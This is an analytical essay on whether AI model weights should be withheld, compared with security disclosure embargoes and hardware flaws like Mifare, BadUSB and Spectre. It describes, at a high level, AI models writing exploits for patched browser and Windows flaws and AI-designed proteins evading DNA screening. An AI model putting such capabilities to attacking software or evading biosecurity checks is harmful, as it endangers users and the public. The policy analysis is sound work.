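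The Firefox tests used only one component of the browser and ran with Anthropic's safeguards switched off. A real attacker would also have to find victims, reach their computers and avoid detection. But the researchers chose Firefox partly because its automatic updates make it a favourable case for defenders. For the flaws in the study, the median time between the public fix and the release containing it was 19 days. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly.

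Windows users are exposed later, after a patch is released but before it reaches their computers. Microsoft's Autopatch service, which manages updates for organisations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's computers, and forces a restart only on day 11. According to Xiao and colleagues, the model would have finished all eight Windows attacks before any of those computers had received the patch. Patching selectively is also risky, because Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and the model could trigger 13 of those.

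This affects the two parts of Project Zero's 90+30 rule differently. During the 90 days, there is no public patch to study, so attackers have to find the flaw themselves. During the 30 days that users get to install the patch, attackers can now learn much more from it, and much sooner, than Project Zero could have assumed in 2021. Withholding the written report for a month still denies attackers some help, but probably less each year.

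AI also makes it easier to find flaws, which strengthens the case for publishing them. If *p* rises from 10% to 50% in Rescorla's inequality, publication becomes worthwhile when secret attacks are as damaging as public ones, rather than nine times as damaging. *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which uses game theory to model software makers, users and an attacker, similarly finds that disclosure can be the best policy only when the attacker needs few resources to search for unknown flaws. But faster attacks on patched flaws raise *C*<sub>pub</sub>, the damage that follows publication, which weakens the case for publishing. No study has yet measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on how quickly a program's users update.

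### Should embargoes shrink?

In the April 2026 debate among open-source maintainers, Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, worried about both rediscovery and leaks through AI tools. Companies that run AI services may train later models on what users type, so a researcher who discusses a secret flaw with a chatbot might help a later user find it. Stanley wondered whether short embargoes would reduce this risk, and thought that maintainers should avoid using AI to write patches or advisories during an embargo.

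Dahlman considered this kind of leak a minor concern because training a new large model takes far longer than the 14 days that the Linux distributors' list allows, and even 90 days is probably too short for the problem to matter much. Dahlman expected repairs to lag behind reports because AI models succeeded only about half the time on simple tests that asked them for code that was both correct and secure.

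Lucas Holt, who maintains a small free operating system called MidnightBSD, objected to immediate publication because a hobbyist with a day job may learn of a flaw at midday and be unable to work on it until the evening. Even if AI writes the patch, somebody has to test it, and Holt's release process then takes several more hours. He didn't expect ninety days but asked for a few days, and suggested that researchers who insist on publishing at once should also use their AI to supply a patch. He also disputed the idea that a flaw is as good as public because a model could find it, arguing that attackers are likely to scan large, popular projects but that perhaps nobody is looking at a small one.

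Holt's point is a good reason not to set one short embargo for every flaw that AI finds. Many people run similar searches on a popular browser, so a flaw there may stay secret for only days, and a shorter embargo does little harm if the maker can fix it that fast. A flaw in an obscure program with one part-time maintainer may stay secret for months, and the maintainer needs the time to repair it. Google has so far kept the longer period for AI discoveries. Willis (2025) announced that Big Sleep, a flaw-finding AI system that Google DeepMind runs with Project Zero, would follow the same 90+30 rule as the human researchers.

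There is evidence that deadlines put pressure on an identifiable party that can produce a fix but has been putting it off. A deadline doesn't help Holt test a patch sooner, because Holt already wants to fix the flaw and lacks only the time. It also puts no pressure on a clinic that hasn't installed a finished patch.

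## What did security researchers do when a flaw could not be patched?

Some flaws never get a complete patch because they lie in a chip's circuits or in devices that the maker cannot update after sale. Researchers who found them usually still waited before publishing the details. Because nobody could use that time to write an ordinary fix, these cases are the closest precedents in security for delaying the release of model weights.

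### The Mifare Classic card

Mifare Classic is a contactless card with a chip from the Dutch company NXP. Passengers in London used one, the Oyster card, to pass through ticket gates, and staff at banks, ministries and military bases used others to open doors. The card and the reader verify each other using a secret key and a cipher (a procedure for scrambling messages) that NXP had kept secret.

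*Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans et al., 2008) put the number of cards in use at about 200 million. The team, at Radboud University Nijmegen, reconstructed the cards' cipher by studying the messages between cards and readers, partly with a home-made device that cost about €40. They could then recover a reader's key in less than a second and copy cards. The cipher was built into the chip, so no update could replace it on cards already issued.

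Radboud University Nijmegen's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic* (2008) reports that the university's team copied a pass and opened a door on its own campus on Friday 7 March 2008. The team warned the government first, that same day, because the cards protected sensitive buildings. Government experts visited on Saturday and confirmed the attack. The team told NXP, the chip's maker, on Sunday and the company behind the new Dutch transport card on Monday. On Wednesday the interior minister informed Parliament, and the university told the public that criminals could copy the cards and that owners should strengthen their other checks. NXP complained that even this announcement revealed too much.

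The researchers planned to publish the full method in October, about seven months after the discovery. NXP wanted them to wait until 2010. The researchers accepted that nobody could replace every card in half a year, but thought that was long enough for owners to review their security and add other measures. The university offered to let an arbitrator settle the date, the Dutch magazine Computable reported, but NXP declined and asked a court in Arnhem to forbid publication.

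On 18 July the court refused to ban publication. According to EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip*, the court held that a ban would violate the researchers' freedom of expression, which a court may restrict only for a convincingly demonstrated and pressing social need. The judge found that the university had acted with due care, that publication would help people take measures against the risk, and that any damage would come from NXP's decision to produce a deficient chip. NXP replied that some customers would need years to change their systems, the legal news service Out-Law reported.

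Some owners used the seven months well. Owners of sensitive Dutch buildings tightened their entry procedures over the first weekend. SecureIDNews (2008) reported that 2 million Dutch building passes contained the chip. NXP said in *Information for Access Management* that it was alerting installers so that they and their customers could decide whether to upgrade, and it recommended newer cards with a stronger cipher.

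Replacement took far longer, and six years later most systems were still phasing out the old cards. Dutch public transport had moved to a newer Mifare Classic chip with the same weak cipher. Operators were blocking a few dozen tampered transport cards a day, and fraud was much lower than it had been with paper tickets and open platforms. Nobody has a comparable figure for building passes, and an entry with a copied pass may look like any other. The security firm Quarkslab later found cards that use the same broken protocol in hotels across the United States, Europe and India (*MIFARE Classic static encrypted nonce and backdoors*).

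### The Megamos car immobiliser

Megamos Crypto is a chip in car keys. The engine starts only if the chip sends the correct response to the car's immobiliser. Roel Verdult and Flavio Garcia, who had both worked on Mifare, and their colleague Barış Ege found three practical ways to recover the chip's secret key. A conference accepted their paper for presentation in August 2013.

The researchers had told the chip's maker about the flaw roughly nine months earlier, according to ITPro's *The curious case of Volkswagen's fight with the car hacking scientists*, which cites the Guardian. They had not talked to Volkswagen, a motor-law blog notes in *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013). The chip's maker could design a better chip, but only the car companies could decide what to do about the cars already on the road. Volkswagen went to the High Court in London, which temporarily barred the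 researchers from publishing the technical content on 25 June 2013.

This case differed from the Dutch one in its facts as well as its outcome. The Nijmegen team had worked out the Mifare cipher from the behaviour of cards and readers, whereas the Megamos researchers had extracted theirs from a key-programming tool sold on the internet. The judge thought that the tool's maker had probably obtained the cipher improperly. The decision was therefore based on confidentiality as well as the danger to car owners, even though a version of the secret was already on sale in the tool.

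Engadget's *UK court sides with Volkswagen on security concerns over key pairing* reported that Garcia refused to publish the paper without its most sensitive material, on the grounds that the public has a right to see the flaws in systems it relies on. The researchers gave their 2013 conference talk without its technical core, according to the programme entry for Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*. In place of the paper, they posted a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that revealed none of the text but would let them prove later what they had written.

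The paper came out in August 2015, after the two sides agreed to remove one sentence describing part of the chip's calculations. By then the chip's maker had known of the flaws for nearly three years. Carmakers could use that time to choose another chip for new models, but owners of existing cars gained little from the delay. Verdult and Garcia (2015), in *Cryptanalysis of the Megamos Crypto Automotive Immobilizer*, suggest steps that knowledgeable users can take themselves to reduce some of the risk. Such owners could have taken these steps in 2013 if they had had the instructions.

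An earlier case went more smoothly. Garcia and others found flaws in Hitag2, another car-key chip, and told NXP six months before publishing. According to Garcia (2018), NXP confirmed the findings and discussed ways to limit the damage. He adds that an immobiliser with a standard, well-tested cipher cost only a couple of dollars more, so the difficulty in both cases was protecting existing cars rather than new ones.

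### BadUSB

A USB stick contains a small chip whose software, called firmware, identifies the device type to the computer. On many sticks, anyone could rewrite the firmware. An attacker could make a stick identify itself as a keyboard and type commands into any computer its owner plugged it into.

Karsten Nohl and a colleague at the German firm SR Labs demonstrated this attack, BadUSB, at a conference in August 2014. They described the problem publicly but kept their code private to give firmware makers time to work out a response, according to BBC's *Attack code for 'unpatchable' USB flaw released*. Help Net Security's *Researchers release BadUSB attack code* explains that only the chip makers could block unauthorised changes, and that even then users might wait years for adequate protection. Until then, all users could do was avoid borrowing or lending USB devices.

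The BadUSB code stayed private for about two months. Adam Caudill and Brandon Wilson then did their own work on the flaw and published their code. "All of this should be public," Caudill told the audience, as quoted in SC Magazine's *Researchers release BadUSB code at DerbyCon*.

Caudill (2014), in *On The Ethics of BadUSB*, gives two reasons. Device makers had dismissed the threat and showed no sign of fixing what they could, and defenders had no way to test the attack they had heard about. Caudill and Wilson wanted users to stop trusting devices blindly, and makers to accept only firmware updates with a valid digital signature.

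According to Caudill, the pair were selective about what they released, although they told their audience that it was "everything we've got". They published firmware that hides part of a stick's storage, makes the stick accept any password, or turns it into a keyboard, which gadgets already on sale could do. They did not publish code that would spread from stick to computer to stick, but Caudill was confident that they could build it.

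The release somewhat increased the risk to ordinary users, because code that helps defenders test a USB stick can also help beginners alter one. Caudill concedes that the tools made simple changes easier to apply, but he argues that the risk did not increase, because anyone skilled enough to do harm could have managed without them. His better argument is that the harmful step, building something that spreads, still took rare skill. He also expected any improvement by the makers to take years to matter, because so many devices were already in use.

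Nohl had already seen partial secrecy fail. In December 2007 he and Henryk Plötz announced that they had reconstructed the Mifare cipher, but they withheld part of it. Their talk spurred on the Nijmegen team, which used a different method and recovered the whole cipher about nine weeks later.

### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown are flaws in a technique processors use to save time. A modern processor guesses which instructions will come next, starts on them early, and discards the results if the guess was wrong. The discarded work leaves traces that a malicious program can use to read passwords and other data it should not be able to access. Together, the two flaws affected most computers and phones then in use.

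Jann Horn of Project Zero reported the Spectre flaws to the processor makers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Other researchers, including a group at Graz University of Technology, found the flaws independently during the embargo. The companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, giving themselves more than twice Project Zero's usual 90 days.

Nobody could rewire the processors already sold, so developers changed the software that ran on them. Operating system makers moved the system's most sensitive memory out of reach of ordinary programs, which blocked Meltdown but reduced speed somewhat. Spectre was harder to address and required separate changes to browsers, programming tools and the processors' internal code. These changes made attacks more difficult but did not remove the underlying weakness.

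This defensive work alerted outsiders to the flaw. Linux developers write their code in public, and late in 2017 observers noticed them hurrying through a large change to the kernel with little explanation. In December an AMD engineer hinted at the reason while arguing that AMD's chips did not need the change. On 2 January the technology news site The Register reported a serious processor flaw, and outside researchers soon reproduced the attack. Google published its findings on 3 January, six days earlier than planned, because it thought the growing speculation was raising the risk of exploitation.

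The embargo also left out people who needed to know. Intel later told members of Congress that it had not informed the US government's computer emergency team before the news broke. CERT/CC learned of the flaws when the public did. It first advised replacing the processor, but soon changed its advice to installing updates. Seven months had not been enough to produce reliable repairs. Some of Intel's updates made computers restart unexpectedly, and later that month the company told customers to stop installing them.

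### What the delays gave

| Case | How long the method stayed private | Why that ended | What changed meanwhile | What remained exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mifare Classic | About 7 months | The researchers reached their planned date, after a court refused a ban | Extra checks at sensitive buildings; security reviews | Cards in use, for years |
| Megamos Crypto | Nearly 3 years, over two of them under an injunction | The parties agreed to remove one sentence | Time to choose another chip for new cars; little for owners | Cars already sold |
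| BadUSB | About 2 months after the public demonstration | Other researchers published their own code | Little; makers dismissed the threat | Sticks with rewritable firmware |
| Spectre and Meltdown | 216 days | Outsiders inferred the flaw from public code changes | Software that blocked Meltdown and hindered Spectre | Existing processors, mainly to Spectre |

The delay helped most where a known organisation could guard against the flaw without fixing it. A ministry cannot repair a Mifare card, but it can put a guard beside the card reader. A transport company can look for cards whose balance does not match its records, and London's transport company promised to block copied cards within 24 hours. Operating system developers could likewise protect a processor they could not change. No organisation could do the same for people who picked up a USB stick, so two months of silence gave defenders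 almost no benefit.

None of the delays was long enough for customers to replace the hardware. The two years NXP proposed would probably not have been enough either, since most systems still had old cards in 2014. A company that asks researchers to keep a flaw secret until customers have replaced the product may therefore be asking for secrecy for most of the product's remaining life. The pressure of publication did not guarantee a good replacement, since the Dutch chose another Mifare Classic chip.

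Researchers could warn owners long before attackers learned the method. The Nijmegen team warned the public after five days and withheld the details for seven months, so a building manager could act in March knowing only that criminals might copy the passes. But other researchers also learn from a warning where to look. After each of Nohl's two partial announcements, the details stayed secret for about two months, and the Spectre and Meltdown embargo collapsed within days once outsiders understood what the Linux changes were for.

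### Should an unfixable flaw stay secret?

Microsoft's objection to publishing unpatched flaws is stronger when no patch will ever come, because attacks may continue as long as the hardware is in use.

Mifare gives this argument some support. The published attacks required access to a genuine reader, but after the full cipher became public in October 2008, the Nijmegen team and Nicolas Courtois of University College London separately found attacks that needed only the victim's card. In *The Dark Side of Security by Obscurity*, Courtois warned that a stranger in the next seat on a train could copy a pass within minutes. He called it "very naive" to believe that disclosure did no harm, and thought secrecy worth having even if it held attackers off for only three extra months. NXP made the narrower point, reported by Out-Law, that exploiting the cipher still took considerable expertise but would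 become easy if ready-made attack software and equipment reached the public.

The researchers reply first that owners who know about a flaw can protect themselves without a patch. Suppose one of the dental clinics locks its medicine cupboard with a Mifare card. NXP cannot fix the card, but a dentist who knows about the flaw can add a padlock that afternoon. Otherwise, the dentist will keep trusting the card and may order the same lock for a second surgery. Secret attacks on an unfixable flaw can also continue for as long as the hardware lasts, so the harm from keeping the flaw secret is as open-ended as the harm that supporters of secrecy expect from publication.

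Buyers also have an interest in disclosure. In *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer in the Long Run*, Schneier (2008) argues that companies make security only as good as their customers know to ask for, and that NXP's customers did not know how to judge what they were buying. He also doubts that secrecy was still keeping criminals out, since a Chinese company was already selling a compatible chip. Courtois, despite his doubts about disclosure, similarly concluded that if researchers had kept quiet, the industry would have gone on treating security as unimportant and NXP would have faced no consequences for a bad product.

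It is harder to say how much detail owners need. An owner such as a dentist needs to know that someone can copy the card, but has no use for details of the cipher. Researchers often have to go beyond a first warning, though, because not everyone believes it. In February 2008 the Dutch research institute TNO reported that tampering with the transport card took advanced equipment, and ten days later the Nijmegen team copied a card without such equipment. Even after the October paper, several companies that built card systems called the attacks impractical because they required a genuine reader, so the team looked for an attack that didn't need one.

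A private demonstration can settle such doubts for a few owners, as it did for the government experts who came to Nijmegen on the first Saturday. But it cannot reach thousands of companies, hospitals and schools, or let outsiders build defences. Two months after the Mifare paper appeared, Radboud University Nijmegen was offering a manuscript with countermeasures against one of the main frauds, in which a fraudster restores a spent card to its earlier balance.

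The evidence therefore supports releasing information about unfixable flaws in stages rather than keeping every such flaw secret. An early warning is easy to defend when owners can add a guard, a padlock or a second check. Researchers can withhold the attack method while owners do so, although rivals may publish it sooner. Releasing ready-made attack tools is the hardest to justify because they help unskilled attackers most, and Caudill and Wilson chose to withhold the self-spreading code. Withholding such tools may only delay public access to them. Quarkslab's later Mifare attacks are now part of the public software for the Proxmark, a device the Nijmegen team used in 2008.

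## Where does the comparison between a software flaw and a model hold, and where does it fail?

The researchers who broke the Mifare card and a developer that delays a weight release both want to give defenders time to act before attackers can. But the researchers withheld a description of an attack, while the developer withholds a working tool that it may let thousands of people use over the internet during the delay.

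| | A software flaw under embargo | A model with delayed weights |
|---|---|---|
| What is secret | How one flaw works | The weights, although people may know what the model can do and use it through hosted access |
| Who holds the secret | The finder, the maker and chosen partners | The developer |
| Who can make the repair | The software's maker | The makers and owners of every system the model could help attack |
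| What counts as repaired | The patch removes the flaw and users have installed it | No agreed test exists |
| Who is under pressure | The maker | No particular defender; the developer has commercial reasons both to publish and to wait |
| When time runs out | The finder publishes, with or without a patch | The developer publishes, waits longer or drops the plan |
| Correcting a mistake | The maker can issue a second patch | The developer can extend the delay, but cannot recall published weights |

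### What carries over

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, describe an embargo as giving defenders a lead in information, and early access to a model as giving them a lead in capability. A lead in capability is easier to discuss openly. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic announced that their new model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major browser and operating system. The announcement warned defenders everywhere without giving attackers the model. The companies preparing fixes for Spectre could not have been as open without telling outsiders where to look for the flaw.

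According to Landolt and colleagues, an embargo works if attackers do not already know the flaw, the maker patches it before anyone rediscovers it, and turning the patch into an attack takes long enough for users to update. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* applies similar reasoning to model weights. Instead of rediscovering a flaw, attackers obtain a comparable model by some other route, and instead of a maker writing a patch, selected defenders put protection in place. The chance that a typical defender finishes in time is

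*P* = *μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>)

where *μ* is the rate at which defenders turn access into working protection, *λ* is the rate at which capable attackers obtain a similar model (both per year), and *τ* is the length of the delay in years. Suppose that a defender needs two years on average (*μ* = 0.5) and attackers need three months (*λ* = 4). A one-year delay then succeeds 11% of the time, and an endless one would succeed in only one case in nine, which is barely better. If the defender worked twice as fast, the one-year delay would succeed about 20% of the time. As with an embargo, the number of days matters much less than what somebody does with them.

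### No single maker to notify

An embargo starts with a message to a company that can fix the flaw, but the developer of a model that finds flaws has no one company to notify. Garg and colleagues, writing for Aspen Digital, point out that communications networks, energy systems and financial platforms run on different software and hardware, and that no company can see all of it. If the developer chooses recipients privately, whole sectors may have no access until similar models are widely available.

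Choosing recipients also has commercial consequences. The maker of a flawed program has an obvious claim to hear about the flaw first, and gains no advantage over its competitors by doing so. But a company with early access to a powerful model can present itself as safer than a rival without it. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) warns that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, has created this kind of gap between firms in different countries. The Aspen Digital proposal would make the eligibility criteria and application process public, so that companies denied access would at least know why.

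With so many systems to repair, nobody can say when the work is finished. Project Zero can check whether a patch exists, but a model's developer would have to estimate what share of the vulnerable systems now have protection, and how good that protection is. Even the repair of a single flaw can be hard to judge. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) tested AI models on attacking and repairing software in five private environments. After a repair had stopped the first attack, another attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals. The intervals were not independent, so 18% is not a general failure rate. Still, a developer that counted blocked attacks would overestimate how much defenders had repaired.

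A model also has abilities unrelated to the delay. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) notes that a general-purpose model given to security teams may also have dangerous abilities in biology, and suggests limiting or removing the abilities those teams don't need. This is sensible during early access, but if the developer later publishes the full weights, the biological abilities become public too, and the security teams' head start will not have prepared anyone for them.

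### Who loses if the time is wasted?

A disclosure deadline puts pressure on a software maker because the flaw will be published even if the maker is too slow to fix it. Delaying the release of model weights creates no such pressure, since it holds back the developer that would otherwise publish them and penalises nobody for wasting the time.

An announced publication date puts some pressure on defenders, since attackers will be able to download the weights afterwards. But suppose the clinic booking company gets early access and ignores it. No finder names the company in a public table, and most of the later harm falls on patients, so, as in Arora, Telang and Xu's model, the company has reason to act later than it should. The developer can also postpone the date, and defenders who expect that have even less reason to hurry.

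The developer's own interests can make the delay too long or too short. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that hosted access protects subscription income, customers' dependence on the service, and data about how they use it. The developer keeps these benefits even if no defender uses the time, so it may wait longer than is best for society. Another developer may publish too early because free weights spread its technology and undercut a competitor's product, while other people are harmed by misuse. Landolt and colleagues note that a developer weighs its own losses from waiting against the benefit to defenders, so it can choose a shorter delay than is best for society.

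This weakens the case for copying a fixed time limit from software security. Software makers tend to patch too late, so someone who finds a flaw can often help by bringing the date forward. AI developers can release weights too early or too late, and an outsider who sees only the announced date cannot tell which mistake it reflects.

### What happens after publication

A published flaw becomes less useful to attackers as users install the patch. Landolt and colleagues assume that the patch reaches another 11% of computers each week, so an attack on the flaw does no damage after nine weeks. They base this rate on an industry average of about 63 days to fix a flaw. In practice, many users never update, but the flaw still becomes less useful over time.

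Published weights keep working, so someone who downloads a flaw-finding model this year can use it, or an improved version of it, next year on software that doesn't exist yet. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* therefore counts this permanence as a loss separate from the continuing harm from misuse.

An old model may still become less useful for attacks if defenders keep checking their code with newer models, because they will already have fixed much of what the old one can find. This protects a well-maintained browser better than a program that nobody maintains, and it depends on defenders continuing the work for years after the delay ends.

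The permanence of published weights also limits what a developer can achieve by releasing them gradually. The term "staged release" has changed meaning, according to a forum post of the same name about AI companies' practices. In 2019 OpenAI used it to mean publishing the weights of successively larger versions of its GPT-2 language model. Today it usually means giving a few users hosted access first and fixing problems before admitting more. A company can roll back hosted access if something goes wrong, but once it has published a smaller model's weights, it can only decide not to publish the next ones.

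### A flaw-finding model as an attack tool

The analogy works better if the model is compared to a tool for finding flaws rather than to a flaw. Security researchers have long published such tools, including fuzzers, which feed huge numbers of random inputs to other software and watch for crashes. Carlini and colleagues recall that when researchers first used fuzzers on a large scale, people worried that the tools would help attackers, and they did. Today defenders rely on fuzzers too, and the OSS-Fuzz project uses them to help secure important open-source programs.

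Carlini and colleagues expect flaw-finding models to follow the same course. They think defenders will gain more in the long run because they can fix mistakes before releasing new code. In the short run, attackers might gain more if developers release the models carelessly, so a delay would cover that period. Nobody has to remove the ability from the model, because software makers can patch each flaw it finds. Anthropic reports these flaws under ordinary coordinated disclosure and publishes the details no later than 90 plus 45 days after the report. On this view, a release delay allows time for thousands of ordinary embargoes to end.

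The order of access matters because defenders have more steps to complete. In Landolt and colleagues' model, an attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while a defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch. They estimated each side's weekly chance of completing each step. If both sides use Mythos Preview, these estimates imply that the attacker is ready after about seven weeks on average and the defender ships a patch after about ten. An attacker with only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, needs nearly twelve weeks, and the defender usually finishes first. In their full simulation, this lead reduced the frequency of attacks by about a quarter.

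The estimates came from a language model playing five security experts, so the number of weeks is uncertain. The reasoning is more convincing than the numbers, but it depends on someone writing a patch for every flaw and users installing it.

The history of fuzzers is also only partly reassuring, because a fuzzer just finds a crash, and somebody with rare skills then has to turn it into an attack. Mythos Preview can both find the flaw and write the attack. In several hundred attempts to exploit patched Firefox flaws, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits. Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for this. The ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning,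 which also made it better at writing patches, so a developer could not easily remove one ability and keep the other.

Models also do not always repair better than they attack. In Heldt and colleagues' five private environments, repair scores were higher than attack scores in two and lower in three. Finding a flaw is also now often quicker than checking and fixing it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. People had to check the serious reports before sending them, and maintainers then had to deal with them. A delay based on how fast the model can search would therefore end far too early.

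### Shevlane and Dafoe's warning

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against adopting the publication norms of computer security. They noted that both sides of the argument over GPT-2 were adopting them. OpenAI called its gradual publication "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, a student who had helped to reproduce the model, objected that software researchers often wait only about a month to publish, while OpenAI was waiting several months. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that, as in information security, researchers needed access to such tools to guard against their misuse.

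Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosure norms for software flaws depend on facts about software. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers might also have found the flaw on their own. Publication therefore helps defenders a lot and attackers relatively little. In fields where these facts differ, the same norms may do harm.

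Outside software, publishing a flaw or a method does not always lead to a defence. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. Owners had no simple and complete remedy except to give up master keys, and locksmiths accused the researcher of acting irresponsibly. Some viruses have no vaccine, so research that helps people make them may not lead to a defence. Instructions for enriching uranium help a country build a bomb, but they do not help neighbouring countries build better bomb shelters.

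AI often imitates people, so the weakness attackers exploit with it may be an ordinary social habit. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive on the phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that is very hard to change. A program that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and wrongly flagging genuine ones. Attackers can also train their systems to evade detectors. A team that built an AI to write fake news found that once its detector removed the obvious fakes, the remaining ones were harder to catch.

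Publication most helps people who can use the knowledge but could not have produced it. Published weights are therefore especially valuable to groups that cannot afford to train a model. The strongest states may not need them, but most potential attackers are less capable.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They set aside the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress, so their conclusion is not a general argument for secrecy, but it challenges the idea that publishing becomes safe after a waiting period.

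They wrote before models could find and exploit software flaws on their own. Their framework gives a more favourable answer for that ability than for voice imitation, because the target is again software, which its makers can often patch.

### A repair in biology

The comparison can extend to biology. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for parts of toxins or dangerous viruses. Most of these programs look for similarity to known dangerous sequences. Researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere found that AI protein-design tools could rewrite a toxin so that the screening might miss it, although the new protein would probably keep the toxin's shape and might still be harmful.

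Microsoft says the team followed the security practice of keeping a "zero-day", a previously unknown flaw, confidential until a patch is in use. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked discreetly for ten months on a patch that went to DNA companies worldwide, and published its findings in October 2025. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that the patched screening caught 97% of the rewritten sequences.

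In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), the team, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, then tested whether someone could evade the patched software by ordering a sequence in pieces. They cut up 5,505 sequences, most of them rewritten by AI, and ran the pieces through four screening tools. Two tools reliably recognised pieces only 50 DNA letters long, and newer versions of the other two did better than earlier ones. At least three of the four tools had caught each rewritten sequence when it was whole, so this tested only whether cutting them up would help an attacker.

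A software patch can remove a particular flaw permanently, but this repair may not last, because it protects only against design tools of roughly today's quality. Wittmann and colleagues found that the screening tools flag fewer pieces as the pieces become less similar to natural sequences. Current design tools seem largely unable to make working proteins that share less than about 30% of their sequence with natural ones. If better design tools can, the existing screening will fail, and no replacement that predicts what a sequence does is ready for use.

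This case followed the security model closely because every DNA order passes through a checkpoint whose owner can improve it. The embargo covered the method of evasion, not model weights. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the work began with a worry about AI tools that were already openly available. After the repair, Wittmann and colleagues still withheld their detailed data, which researchers must request through a biosecurity organisation. Better screening only addresses misuse that involves ordering DNA, so a developer considering a release delay would need to find a checkpoint for every other route to misuse.

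### Delaying the news of a capability

Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities, a June 2024 proposal, adapts the security practice to dual-use AI capabilities, which could seriously threaten public safety but may also help defenders. Anyone who finds evidence of such a capability would report it to a coordinator, which would pass the important reports to defenders before the public hears about them.

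The finder may be the developer, a hired tester, an independent researcher or a government evaluator. The coordinator would preferably be an office of the US government. It would have an initial staff of 15 and an annual budget of about $8 million to handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year. It would send each report to a working group for that type of risk, led by an agency with the relevant expertise. Other defenders could include AI companies, computing providers and DNA manufacturers. The developer would need to notify only the coordinator, which would be responsible for finding everyone else who should be told.

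The proposal delays news of a capability, not the release of the weights. Its reports would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods. The plan works only if attackers either do not know the capability exists or cannot access a model that has it. The proposal lists premature publication of weights as one way they might get access. A developer could follow the reporting procedure and still undo its benefit by publishing the weights a week later.

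A capability is also hard to keep secret once hosted access begins, because any customer may discover it. Confidential reporting is therefore most useful during training and testing, while a release delay can continue after the public learns of the capability. The proposal has no equivalent of Project Zero's deadline, so if an agency does not act on a report, nobody is due to publish it.

The proposal gives two hypothetical examples. In the first, a developer discovers during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. Federal agencies use the model to find the weaknesses, and makers fix them. A year later an adversary builds a similar model and achieves little with it. In the second, academic researchers find that a biological design tool could help people make dangerous viruses. Agencies consider restricting access to the tool, improving DNA screening and speeding up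 work on vaccines, but many more people may have similar tools within 6 to 12 months, and the working group has to keep monitoring them.

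## What happened when GPT-2 and GLM-5.3 were held back?

OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai each announced a language model, said that people might misuse it, and delayed releasing its full weights. OpenAI withheld GPT-2's full weights for almost nine months in 2019, citing worries about convincing fake text. Z.ai was worried about attacks on software and withheld GLM-5.3's full weights for eleven days in August 2026.

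### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it, one word or piece of a word at a time. OpenAI trained it on the text of about eight million web pages. It took ten tries to write a fluent news story from an opening about scientists who find English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

In *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), OpenAI said people might use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). It therefore published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and training code. It promised to discuss the decision publicly after six months.

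| Date in 2019 | Size of the version published | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million weights | 0 |
| Early May | 355 million | About 80 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 187 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 264 |

OpenAI said the gaps between releases gave people time to study each version and gave the company time to see what they did with it. Before each release, it considered how easily different users could generate coherent text, how much human editing the text needed, what misuse had come to light, and how soon someone else would publish something similar. In May it also released samples from all four versions so researchers could start building detectors before they had the larger models' weights. Selected partners got the two largest versions early, under a legal agreement.

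### What OpenAI learned from waiting

Four outside institutions studied the model during the delay. Researchers at Cornell University tested whether readers believed its articles. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-Month Follow-Up* (2019), 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing, and found it could then produce propaganda for each ideology. The University of Oregon looked for bias in the model, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors could still identify its text after fine-tuning.

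The Cornell group also asked readers to score each version's credibility out of ten. The largest scored 6.91, the 774-million version 6.72 and the 355-million version 6.07. In *GPT-2: 1.5B Release* (2019), OpenAI said these scores made it more inclined to publish the largest version, because most of the gain in credibility had come with the 774-million version, whose weights were already public.

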